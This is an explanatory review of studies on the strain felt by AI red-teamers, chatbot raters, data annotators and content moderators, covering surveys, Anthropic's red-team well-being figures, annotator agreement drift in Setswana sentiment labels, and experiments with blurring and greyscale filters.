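Besides surveying 67 content workers, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 22 people between June and August 2023, when red-teaming AI models was still a new job. They then discussed their conclusions with 14 people in two workshops. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees were red-teamers, and the closest match in the workshops was one volunteer AI tester.

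The nine red-teamers in the survey worked with content for a median of 15 hours a week, and for 1.5 hours a day without a break. By comparison, 41 of all 67 respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content, and the median unbroken stretch was 3.5 hours a day.

Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". Those with more weekly exposure reported sleeping worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Weekly exposure accounts for about 13% of the variation in sleep (the square of the correlation). With only 67 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues report only statistically significant correlations, which may mean that they calculated others and left them out.

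These figures cover all the respondents, most of whom did no red-teaming, and Zhang and colleagues did not report sleep or nightmares separately for those who did. Pendse and colleagues still cite *AURA*, along with a newspaper article by two people who had tried the work, as evidence of impaired sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers. In the whole sample, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. The papers are also not independent. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote *AURA*, Pendse and colleagues' paper and Gillespie and colleagues' essay, and the two later works rely on *AURA* for much of their material on red-teamers.

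The evidence on guilt comes from interviews and open survey answers. Zhang and colleagues found signs of moral injury in people who viewed content that conflicted with their values and in people who did adversarial work. They write that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. Two survey respondents described guilt and intrusive thoughts about their past choices at work, but the paper does not identify either as a red-teamer.

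Zhang and colleagues did not use a questionnaire to measure moral injury, so their study can't show how many red-teamers had it or how badly. When they showed workshop participants eleven challenges of content work, moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least. But most of these participants were moderators, content designers or annotators, so their weaker agreement may only mean that moral injury is less common in those jobs.

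Five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support such as therapy, compared with 48 of all 67 respondents. Zhang and colleagues regard this as under-use, but with only nine red-teamers, the difference could easily be due to chance. The interviews suggest why some people did not use support. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to seek it, and another interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", although everyone in the survey reported having access to professional support.

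One interviewee, a moderator who sometimes spent nearly a whole day on reports of toxic content, said that becoming hardened to harmful material "can cloud" judgement. The researchers had none of the moderator's decisions to check this against, so we don't know whether the moderator missed more violations or only worried about doing so.

### Anthropic's well-being survey

Ganguli and colleagues give a much more positive account, writing that red-team members enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. But the figures they publish come from a detailed well-being survey of a smaller group, which Anthropic had asked to read finished conversations and rate how well the attacks had worked. They mention surveys and informal feedback from the attackers but give no results.

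In the survey, reviewers rated how much the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Anthropic received 49 responses from 15 people.

| Feeling | Average | Feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 | Upset | 0.31 |
| Active | 1.33 | Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Alert | 1.02 | Nervous | 0.24 |
| Determined | 0.98 | Afraid | 0.24 |
| Inspired | 0.92 | Hostile | 0.16 |

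The negative feelings were weak on average, but an average can hide a few bad reactions. The average for "upset" would still be 0.31 if five responses had rated it 3 and the other 44 had rated it 0. The positive ratings weren't high either, since even "attentive" fell below the middle of the scale. The evidence of enjoyment comes mostly from the comments, where one reviewer called the tasks "so fun". The survey was optional, and Anthropic at first sent it after every ten tasks, so people who liked the work and kept doing it probably count for more in the averages.

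These reviewers had not provoked the answers they read, so their low shame scores are weak evidence about the guilt that worries Pendse and colleagues.

Anthropic also took care to protect the participants. After interviewing online safety specialists, Ganguli and colleagues gave them specific warnings about the content. The researchers encouraged attackers to choose only topics they could tolerate, take breaks and limit their time on the task. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, earned at least $20 an hour regardless of output, and shared a chat channel with each other and the researchers. Most attackers were instead paid $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so their pay depended on how fast they worked.

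These conditions could explain much of the difference from *AURA*. A crowdworker who disliked the task could stop, while many of Zhang and colleagues' participants had done content work for years as their main job, and most of the red-teamers among them also moderated or labelled content. The questions differed too. Anthropic asked how the latest tasks had made people feel, and someone can enjoy an afternoon's work but still sleep badly after a year of it. Zhang and colleagues asked about lasting effects, in interviews that gave people room to describe their worst experiences.

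A single red-teaming session can also have both good and bad effects on the same people. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. The participants tried to make language models repeat stereotypes about them. Each attended one session of two to two and a half hours and filled in questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the red-teaming. They felt stress and had negative thoughts about their group's identity, but they also gained a stronger sense of agency because they saw themselves as guardians protecting others from harmful AI.

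The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed possible symptoms of trauma, so an unscreened group might have reacted worse. The study had no comparison group because all 20 participants did the red-teaming, so it is unclear how much of the stress came from attacking a model and how much from spending two hours on a painful subject.

### How strain could weaken a test

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ganguli and colleagues tested whether strained red-teamers find fewer of the faults that matter. Kim and colleagues gave participants the NASA Task Load Index after the session, but this questionnaire measures self-rated workload and performance, not the number of faults found. Strain might spoil a test in several ways, but the evidence for each is thin.

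| Possible effect of strain | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the worst topics | Conjectured | Topic counts from Anthropic's attackers |
| Writing milder prompts | Conjectured | None in these studies |
| Stopping early | Conjectured | Length of Anthropic's conversations |
| Using less imagination | Conjectured | Research on stress and creativity in other settings |
| Rating severity differently | Reported | One moderator's remark in *AURA* |
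| Leaving the job | Conjectured | *AURA* participants who saw no prospect of promotion |

It is hard to tell from the attacks alone whether red-teamers avoided upsetting subjects. When reviewers labelled 1,000 of the attacks on Anthropic's models by topic, discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common, while child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were less common. The red-teamers may have avoided the most upsetting subjects, as the instructions allowed, or they may just have thought of insults first. Ganguli and colleagues also found no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, a subject hardly anyone would avoid out of distress.

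Letting red-teamers refuse any topic that upsets them can conflict with testing thoroughly, because the topics that upset nearly everyone may go untested. A company could cover those topics by asking for volunteers who can tolerate a particular subject, or by hiring specialists.

Short or repetitive attacks can have causes other than emotional strain. Most of the conversations lasted between one and four exchanges, although the instructions asked for four. An attacker might stop early out of disgust, or because the attack had already worked. Some attackers repeatedly asked for an insulting word, changing only the target group and the word's first letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this repetition to the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible. A manager who saw only these attacks might have diagnosed burnout, when changing how people were paid could have been the better remedy.

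Severity ratings are a particular problem because raters already disagree so much. Ganguli and colleagues compared each attacker's rating of success with those of three reviewers. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as successes and lower ratings as failures. If a hardened reviewer starts to give a 2 where they once gave a 3, the same attack changes from a success to a failure. A supervisor could easily miss the change amid so much ordinary disagreement.

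A rater's background can also affect the rating. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated conversations about their group as more harmful than outsiders did. If the work drives away people from such groups, or a company excuses them from it to protect them, average harm ratings could fall even though no individual rater has changed.

Pendse and colleagues are mostly concerned that stress may make red-teamers less imaginative. They cite research in which lasting, uncontrollable stress limited people's creativity, and a writer on journalism who says that traumatised reporters can feel less mentally agile. The idea is plausible because red-teaming depends on inventing attacks that nobody has tried, but Pendse and colleagues present it as a question for future research.

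Teams may also lose experienced red-teamers. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that the way to grow in the job was to gain a new skill and then leave. That complaint was about careers and does not show that people leave because of distress. But if the most successful red-teamers do feel the most guilt, strain could make them the most likely to leave.

Anthropic nearly collected data that could settle some of these questions. Its published record of each conversation includes an anonymous number for the attacker, the attacker's own rating, and a score from a separate AI model trained to judge how harmful the assistant's answers were. Anthropic also assigned attackers to versions of the assistant at random. If each attacker had regularly filled in a well-being questionnaire under the same number, a researcher could have checked whether attackers obtained less harmful answers, or tried fewer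 topics, when they felt worse. Anthropic instead gave the detailed questionnaire to the reviewers, whose responses were anonymous.

### Proposed protections

Most of Pendse and colleagues' proposals come from other professions. Actors use "de-roling", habits that remind them who they are apart from the character they have just played. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of a session, or imagine the malicious user as another person working alongside them. Actors also debrief by talking with others about how it felt to play a part. A red team could discuss what it was like to succeed with an attack as well as which tactics worked. Pendse and colleagues think non-disclosure agreements may not cover feelings, in which case red-teamers from different companies could hold these discussions together.

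The idea of varying assignments comes from social work, where monotonous caseloads can contribute to a loss of compassion. A manager could move red-teamers between subjects so that nobody spends months on child abuse. Pendse and colleagues also suggest that companies pay current and former content moderators to provide peer support. Surveys offer some indirect evidence for this, since they have found less distress among moderators who got support from colleagues.

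Some red-teamers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed worked from a prepared list of prompts, which they sent to the model before judging its answers. One of them found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". Red-teamers who use a list don't have to invent harmful prompts themselves, which may well reduce their guilt. But someone still has to write the list, and the test covers only the weaknesses that the writer thought of. Prepared prompts are probably better suited to checking whether a known fault has returned than to finding new ones.

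Automation could spare people much more of the work but leave the remaining red-teamers worse off. Developers already use AI models to generate attacks on other models, but one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees doubted that anyone could fully automate work at the edge of a new technology. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will spend less on the well-being of the few people who remain, because their work will be even less visible. Pendse and colleagues add that they may receive the strangest and most disturbing cases, which automated tools are likely to handle worst.

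The researchers who made these proposals did not test them. Zhang and colleagues discussed their recommendations with workshop participants but acknowledge that they did not try them out in an organisation. The discussion exposed practical problems. For example, one participant said they would be less likely to attend career events because these would take time away from assigned production hours. Pendse and colleagues show that other professions use de-roling and debriefing, but this is weak evidence that the practices prevent harm. Researchers have tested screen tools such as blurring on people who review images, but blurring an answer would not help with the strain of writing the prompt.

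A trial would need to count the faults each group found as well as measure how its members felt, because prepared prompts or free choice of topic could make red-teamers feel better but leave more faults undiscovered.

### Staff at AI laboratories and government institutes

AI companies acknowledge that the work can be hard on people. Gillespie and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers have called it "rather unsavory work" and that Microsoft's guidance describes it as "mentally taxing". According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's account of its work with outside red-teamers mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. At the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to be kind to their red teams. These statements don't show how much support staff receive or whether it helps.

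Permanent employees have more security than contractors, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that these employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. Raising concerns in public may also break a non-disclosure agreement. Even where therapy is available, strict performance targets and fear for their jobs can keep people from using it. Gillespie and colleagues therefore criticise organisers of red-teaming events who conclude that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call.

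Most of the figures on strain describe people who don't work at AI laboratories. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed crowdworkers, and Kim and colleagues studied students and graduates. Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their contractors but, to protect respondents, did not record who employed them. The results therefore can't be broken down to show how laboratory staff are doing. None of the figures describe evaluators at government AI institutes.

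In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or related work. Six were red-teamers, engineers or managers at technology companies, and two worked on government projects as interns or outside experts. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found that resistance and inertia within organisations made red-teaming less effective, and that vulnerable red-teamers were marginalised. These interviews can't establish how common strain is, but they suggest that a company may waste good red-teaming for reasons unrelated to the red-teamers' state of mind.

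Evidence on short testing periods is also indirect. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that the team was "always overbooked" because the company was releasing so many features. Another expected the volume of work to rise sharply and said that everyone on the team was nervous about it. A team with only a few days to test a model might reuse attacks it already knows, but this is conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare teams with longer and shorter testing periods.

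Outsiders would struggle to make such a comparison. Gillespie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and that outside researchers had little opportunity to study commercial red teams. Companies could study their own staff, but employees may reasonably see regular mood checks as surveillance. Employers also have reason to be reluctant, because evidence that the work is making people ill could increase their legal liability.

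## Raters and annotators working against deadlines

Rating chatbot answers can wear people down even when nothing they read is disturbing. Many raters work against a timer, repeat the same few steps all day and don't know whether they'll have work next week.

### How raters score answers

OpenAI pays contractors to read real conversations with ChatGPT and score the model's replies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, which relays reporting by the technology news site 404 Media, describes the process. A contractor reads a user's message, which a filter has tried to strip of personal information, and sums up in one sentence what the user wanted. The contractor then compares four answers from ChatGPT and notes at least three points on which they do or don't match the behaviour expected of the model. The contractor scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7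 (hard to improve) and explains the choice in writing.

Four answers of 300 words each take almost five minutes to read at an ordinary pace, before the rater has compared them or written anything. Raters who have only a few minutes for such a task must skim.

### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, ran the survey with the campaign group TechEquity between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. Respondents worked for 28 firms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and earned a median of $15 an hour. Their jobs included rating search results, training chatbots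 and moderating content.

Many of these firms set an "average estimated time" for each task, and 69% of respondents had to meet such targets. More than half of those people, or at least a third of all respondents, said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week.

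One Telus worker had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long, and was not paid for extra time. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform had two hours to "break" a model with hostile prompts and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

Workers also found it hard to tell what their employers wanted. Only 14% said the standards for keeping their accounts in good standing were completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that did not cover many of the answers raters saw. Workers who misjudge the standards can lose pay, since 31% of respondents had been suspended and 88% of those people went unpaid during the suspension.

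In the survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health services, 22% could use remote therapy and 11% had paid wellness time. 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, so deadlines were not the only reason they needed support.

Both organisations have an interest in the results. The union is campaigning for better pay and job security for GlobalLogic's raters. In the survey's press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), the union's president says that "the solution to this organized greed is organized labor". Recruiting through union members and workers' networks probably reached people with grievances more easily than contented ones, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general, even if the answers are accurate. Some figures are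 also inconsistent. For example, the share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not report burnout or fatigue scores or check workers' ratings against correct answers, so their claim that poor conditions make AI systems riskier rests on what workers believe about their own accuracy. US legislators made a similar claim, also without testing it, in a letter that UCLA Anderson Review quotes.

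Time limits alone may explain the errors. Someone given five minutes to review a three-hour video will miss things, however rested and content they are. A longer time limit would help them, but paid wellness time would not.

### Google's raters and other contractors

Complaints about time limits date from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites Bloomberg reporting that raters sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer. The Nation (2025) printed an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic, whose raters work on Google's Gemini model, declined to comment.

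Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip questions far outside their knowledge. New instructions then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't understand, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites documents that TechCrunch had seen. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work.

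In an interview that AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite, a union member who rates for GlobalLogic said that raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini, so that they could finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. If that is right, raters could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently when they evaluate it, even if they are not tired.

The same pressures affect better-paid contractors. In October 2026 Bianet, a Turkish news site, described the experience of "Victoria", a communications expert who worked for a leading AI laboratory through a staffing platform. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total as she sat refreshing the screen for tasks. She left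 after a little over two months. Bianet names neither the platform nor the laboratory, so readers have only her account.

Unpaid waiting is common in this kind of work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform, about a third of it unpaid. Bianet writes that research led from Utrecht University shows unpredictable work "directly drives" distress, anxiety and burnout. This causal claim may be too strong, because one of the two studies Bianet names is, according to its subtitle, about where such work takes place and what types of people do it.

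*OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, September 2026) is another account of 404 Media's reporting. In it, a contractor who had trained models for several firms admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Another contractor, who lost the job after using AI to do the rating, had felt "no joy in the work". The staffing firm Mercor, which employed two of 404 Media's sources, replied that its contracts forbid using AI models and that it immediately removes anyone who does.

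Nobody measured burnout in these contractors. They sound disengaged, and detachment from the work is one component of burnout, but the contractor who chose at random spoke of feeling guilty early on about doing this kind of work, not of exhaustion or time limits.

### Measuring agreement with Randolph's kappa

When ratings have no agreed right answer, the simplest measure of consistency is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs would agree even if they chose labels at random, and a kappa statistic corrects for this.

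Justus Randolph's version, from 2005, assumes that people labelling at random would use every label equally often. With k labels to choose from, two such people would agree 1/k of the time. If P is the share of pairs that actually agree, then

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Like Fleiss's kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level.

Suppose three annotators label ten tweets, with five labels available. Each tweet gives three pairs of annotators, so there are 30 pairs in all. The annotators are unanimous on seven tweets, which gives 21 agreeing pairs. On the other three tweets they split two to one, which gives one agreeing pair each. P is therefore 24/30, or 0.80, and

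κ = (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75

Under Randolph's convention, a kappa of 0.75 or more is "excellent" and one below 0.40 is "poor". Fleiss's kappa, which the Anthropic researchers used for ratings of red-team attacks, estimates chance agreement from how often people used each label, so it gives lower scores than Randolph's kappa when annotators mostly use one or two labels.

A high kappa does not mean that the labels are right. If three tired annotators marked every tweet "neutral", they would agree perfectly, so fatigue could in principle raise agreement.

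### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Few labelling projects publish enough detail to show how agreement between annotators changed over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) does so for tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mostly in South Africa and Botswana. Three undergraduates, all native speakers, labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled seven batches of 500. Each student chose when to work. The software hid each student's labels from the others and recorded the time of every label.

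Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in batch 1 to 0.82 in batch 4, then dropped to 0.64 in batch 5 and 0.60 in batch 7. If the calculation used all five labels, pairs of students agreed on about 94% of labels in batch 1 and 68% in batch 7. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as excellent but doesn't show the decline. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

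The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was consistent for two of the three students, who also had more runs of five or more from batch 5 onwards. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", or labelling without much thought.

The university calendar may be one reason for this. The students worked on batch 5 from 10 to 18 April, when tests and assignment deadlines clustered around the end of the academic quarter on 17 April. They worked on batch 7 from 24 April to 24 May, as the end of the semester approached. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that academic pressure made the students spread their work over more days, and they attribute the longer runs and falling agreement to reduced engagement.

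### Other explanations for the fall in agreement

Fatigue is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked the students how tired, stressed or busy they were. With only three students, one person's change of habit could greatly affect the result.

The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under 9 seconds by batch 6. This does not look like simple rushing, because most of the speedup came between batches 1 and 2, when agreement was stable, and students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. They may have become faster with practice. Because the students set their own pace, these results do not show that the time limits at Telus or Outlier are harmless.

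The longer runs of identical labels are weaker evidence of inattentive labelling than they seem. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. An attentive annotator who received tweets in this mix in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels, because neighbouring tweets often deserve the same label. If only 5% of a batch were positive and the rest evenly divided, the average would be about 1.8. A change in the mix of tweets could account for much of the increase.

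The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Agreement between students who labelled the same tweet dropped sharply once they did so more than a minute apart, and was then the same for gaps of up to a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who label a tweet at almost the same time have similar energy levels and a similar view of borderline cases. But if that were the whole explanation, students who labelled a tweet 20 minutes apart should have agreed nearly as well as those who did so within a minute.

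Another possibility is that the students sometimes sat together and talked. Three people labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, they must have been within a few tweets of each other. The software hid their labels but could not stop them from talking. If they did confer, the very high agreement in the early batches did not measure independent judgement, and part of the later decline happened because they began to work separately. The logs are not enough to establish whether they conferred.

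The gap between labels also grew during the project, from an average of less than a day in batches 1 and 2 to more than 20 days in batch 7. Differences between early and late batches could therefore be due to the length of the gap. To control for this, a researcher would have to compare tweets with equally long gaps from different points in the project.

The deadlines are an equally uncertain cause. Agreement did not recover in batch 6, which the students presumably labelled in the week after the quarter ended. They may still have been tired, or the deadlines may have had little effect.

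Abdulmumin and colleagues ruled out two simple ways the later tweets might have been harder. Kappa hardly varied with a tweet's length, and it was the same for tweets that software had identified as more likely to be in another language. Neither check captures irony, which the researchers consider a main reason negative and neutral tweets are hard to tell apart. The students were told to label a factual statement about a bad event as neutral and an explicit judgement as negative. A student who gradually required more explicit criticism before choosing "negative" would be shifting their response criterion, which could happen without fatigue.

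The researchers suggest giving annotators the same small set of practice tweets at the start of every batch, which would help to show who has changed. A student who labels a tweet differently in May than in March has drifted, regardless of how the other two label it. Adding a short questionnaire on fatigue each time would show whether the drift follows the fatigue. The researchers also advise finishing each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours. That might raise agreement, but it would give annotators who were already short of time another deadline to meet.

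### Mood and session length

Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also fell over successive batches in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets, as it did among the three students, although nobody investigated why. They cite three older papers on crowdworkers as evidence that performance declines with longer sessions and repetition. Judging by their titles, those papers are about the quality of non-experts' labels, the use of crowdworkers in user studies, and workers' demographics and personality, so session length was probably a side issue.

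Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, studied people labelling misogynistic tweets on Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk. One of the nine workers they interviewed described how his threshold for hate speech could change with his mood, saying that he might choose "non-hate speech" on a day when he felt that the whole world was too sensitive.

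Another worker could keep working on most tasks but had to leave her computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. She found the work exhausting even when she stayed emotionally detached. One annotator's habit is little evidence of a common limit, although Mackworth's watchers also needed a break after half an hour.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the labels of 109 workers with those of experts, but they barred these workers from the interviews, so we can't check whether the people who described mood and fatigue made more mistakes. The main experiment was also too short to show much about long sessions. Each worker labelled 30 tweets, and the whole task, including questionnaires, took 18 minutes on average.

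Workers in the experiment did differ greatly from one another. In the first round, which asked only whether a tweet was hate speech, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70% of tweets and centrists on 58%. Differences like these could hide an effect of mood, so a researcher looking for one has to follow the same people over time.

Insecure pay can also make people more careful. Several of the interviewed workers followed the instructions even when they disagreed, because they feared the client would reject their work and refuse to pay. One worker with a good record on the platform felt freer to give his own opinion. Financial pressure may therefore bring labels closer to the written rules when the rules are clear, but it may only encourage people to guess what the client wants when standards are vague and time limits are short.

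### How a drifting label reaches a model

Abdulmumin and colleagues combined the students' labels by majority vote, keeping any label that at least two students had chosen. They trained and tested models only on tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, using 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for a final test.

A majority vote removes most scattered mistakes. If three annotators choose between two labels and each independently mislabels a random 10% of tweets, the majority is wrong on only about 3%. But if tiredness or a shared habit leads all three to misjudge the same 10%, the majority is wrong on all of those tweets, and a model trained on the labels will learn the same mistake.

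The test may not reveal the annotators' drift, because the same people produced the test's correct labels in the same months. A model that has learned the drift will score higher on the drifted labels than one that follows the original instructions. The Setswana test set has about 345 tweets. If just 20 of them had drifted from negative to neutral, a model that reproduced the drift could gain almost 6 percentage points on one that did not. The best result from OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the best of the models trained on the students' labels by about that much, 62.5% to 56.7%. There is no evidence that drift caused this gap, but drift in about 20 labels could be enough to change a ranking.

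Chatbot ratings can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If one rating in ten is random, the figure drops to 68%, and if one in ten always goes to B, it drops to 63%. Most ratings still favor A in both cases, so the contractor who doubted that choosing at random made much difference may have been right, at least on a project with thousands of raters.

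Small groups of raters offer less protection. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology ran simulations based on five real sets of ratings to see when a test could reliably distinguish a better model from a worse one. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per example were often too few, and tests meant to capture the range of human opinion generally needed more than ten.

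Adding raters will not correct an error that they all share. If everyone has three minutes for an answer that takes ten to check, they may all favour replies that are short and sound confident. This is conjecture, since none of these studies compared ratings made under different time limits. If it is true, a company that trains on the ratings would teach its model to sound confident. A company that uses them only to measure its systems, as Google says it does, would see scores rise while the answers got no better.

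## Experiments that change what reviewers see on screen

Surveys of moderators can't easily separate the effect of disturbing images from other causes of distress. Experiments can do this better by randomly assigning people to see either altered images or the originals. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the alteration is the likely cause. Researchers have tried this with pictures, videos and text, and some measured both how people felt and how well they judged. Their results show whether protecting reviewers makes their decisions worse, at least in short tasks.

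### Blurring images

Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an image a reviewer needs to see to recognise it as pornographic or violent. They designed six versions of an image-checking task. One had no blur, one a medium blur and one a strong blur. The other three had a strong blur that reviewers could reduce, in one version with a slider, in another by clicking on part of the image, and in the third by hovering the mouse pointer over part of it. Clicking cleared that part permanently, while hovering cleared it only until the pointer moved away. The researchers had so far tried the task only on harmless images.

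In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) ran the full experiment on Mechanical Turk. They used 180 images, some of them photographs and others cartoons or similar artificial images. A third were sexual, a third violent and a third safe. Each worker judged nine images, three of each kind, and then filled in questionnaires. The whole task took about 14 minutes and paid $1.71.

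| Version | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained | Would feel burned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% | 32% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% | 16% |
| Strong blur, slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear | 1.6 points lower | 51% | 46% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear | 0.4 points higher | 18% | 21% |

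Workers with the fixed strong blur expected less exhaustion but misclassified many more images. Those who could clear the blur were about as accurate as those who saw the originals, and no version took significantly longer than another. Workers who could clear the blur by hovering expected significantly less exhaustion overall than those who saw no blur, so Das and colleagues recommend hovering.

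The questionnaire asked people to imagine doing this work as a job, so their answers were predictions, made just after looking at nine images. The benefits were smaller on questions about current feelings, and the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings did not differ significantly between versions. Workers also completed a short form of PANAS, a questionnaire on positive and negative emotions. The short form covers the same ten feelings that Anthropic's red-team reviewers rated. Workers with the slider reported more positive emotions than those who saw no blur, but negative emotions hardly differed. With six versions and so many questions, one or two significant differences could easily arise by chance.

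The groups were also fairly small. The published percentages suggest that roughly 30 to 40 people answered the exhaustion questions for each version, although the plan was to assign 100 workers to each.

Das and colleagues argue that simply knowing you can control what you see makes the work less draining. The clicking version counts against this, since it also gave people control but its users expected the most exhaustion. They probably found the repeated clicking tiresome.

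The slider's 4.5-point drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, but if it is real, a moderator who reviews 1,000 images a shift would make 45 more mistakes. Das and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the worker chose the right category. They did not report separately how often workers passed violent images as safe and how often they flagged safe ones, so we can't tell from their results whether blurring changed workers' sensitivity or their response criterion.

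### Greyscale and cartoon filters

Removing the colour from an image makes blood less vivid but leaves the shapes clear. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring with reviewers handling real queues of content at Google, where both researchers worked. They measured review quality and handling time, and used PANAS scores to compare each reviewer's emotions before and after the change.

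Greyscale increased reviewers' positive emotions, and Das and colleagues report that the reviewers still flagged the most violent images effectively. This is probably the best evidence for any of the filters, because the reviewers were doing their normal jobs. However, people can feel more positive without being less distressed, and a before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of other changes over the same period.

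Later papers give conflicting accounts of what blurring did. Das and colleagues write that it lowered accuracy and irritated reviewers. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) write that both filters improved emotional responses without harming performance. In their own summary, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan say only that a full blur "can be challenging to reviewers". Das and colleagues write that Google's reviewers could see the original by hovering over a blurred image but, oddly, they also describe this blur as non-interactive. If reviewers could clear the blur, they disliked something close to the design that Das and colleagues recommend. Hovering may be a nuisance to someone who has to do it all day but not to a person who checks nine images.

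Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, extended this research to video by testing six ways of making the work easier to bear. They recruited 280 Mechanical Turk workers to review footage of car crashes and excluded the most disturbing clips for ethical reasons. Three of the methods altered the footage by blurring it, converting it to greyscale or making it look like a cartoon. Two showed workers text or videos about how their work would prevent accidents. The last showed them pleasant videos between the crash clips.

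Negative emotions rose significantly with four of the techniques, but not with the cartoon filter or the pleasant videos. Lee and colleagues conclude that these two reduce negative emotions, which may be right but does not follow from this pattern alone. If the average rose by 2.0 points in one group and 1.6 in another, the first rise might be statistically significant and the second not, even though the groups hardly differed. A direct comparison between the groups is better evidence.

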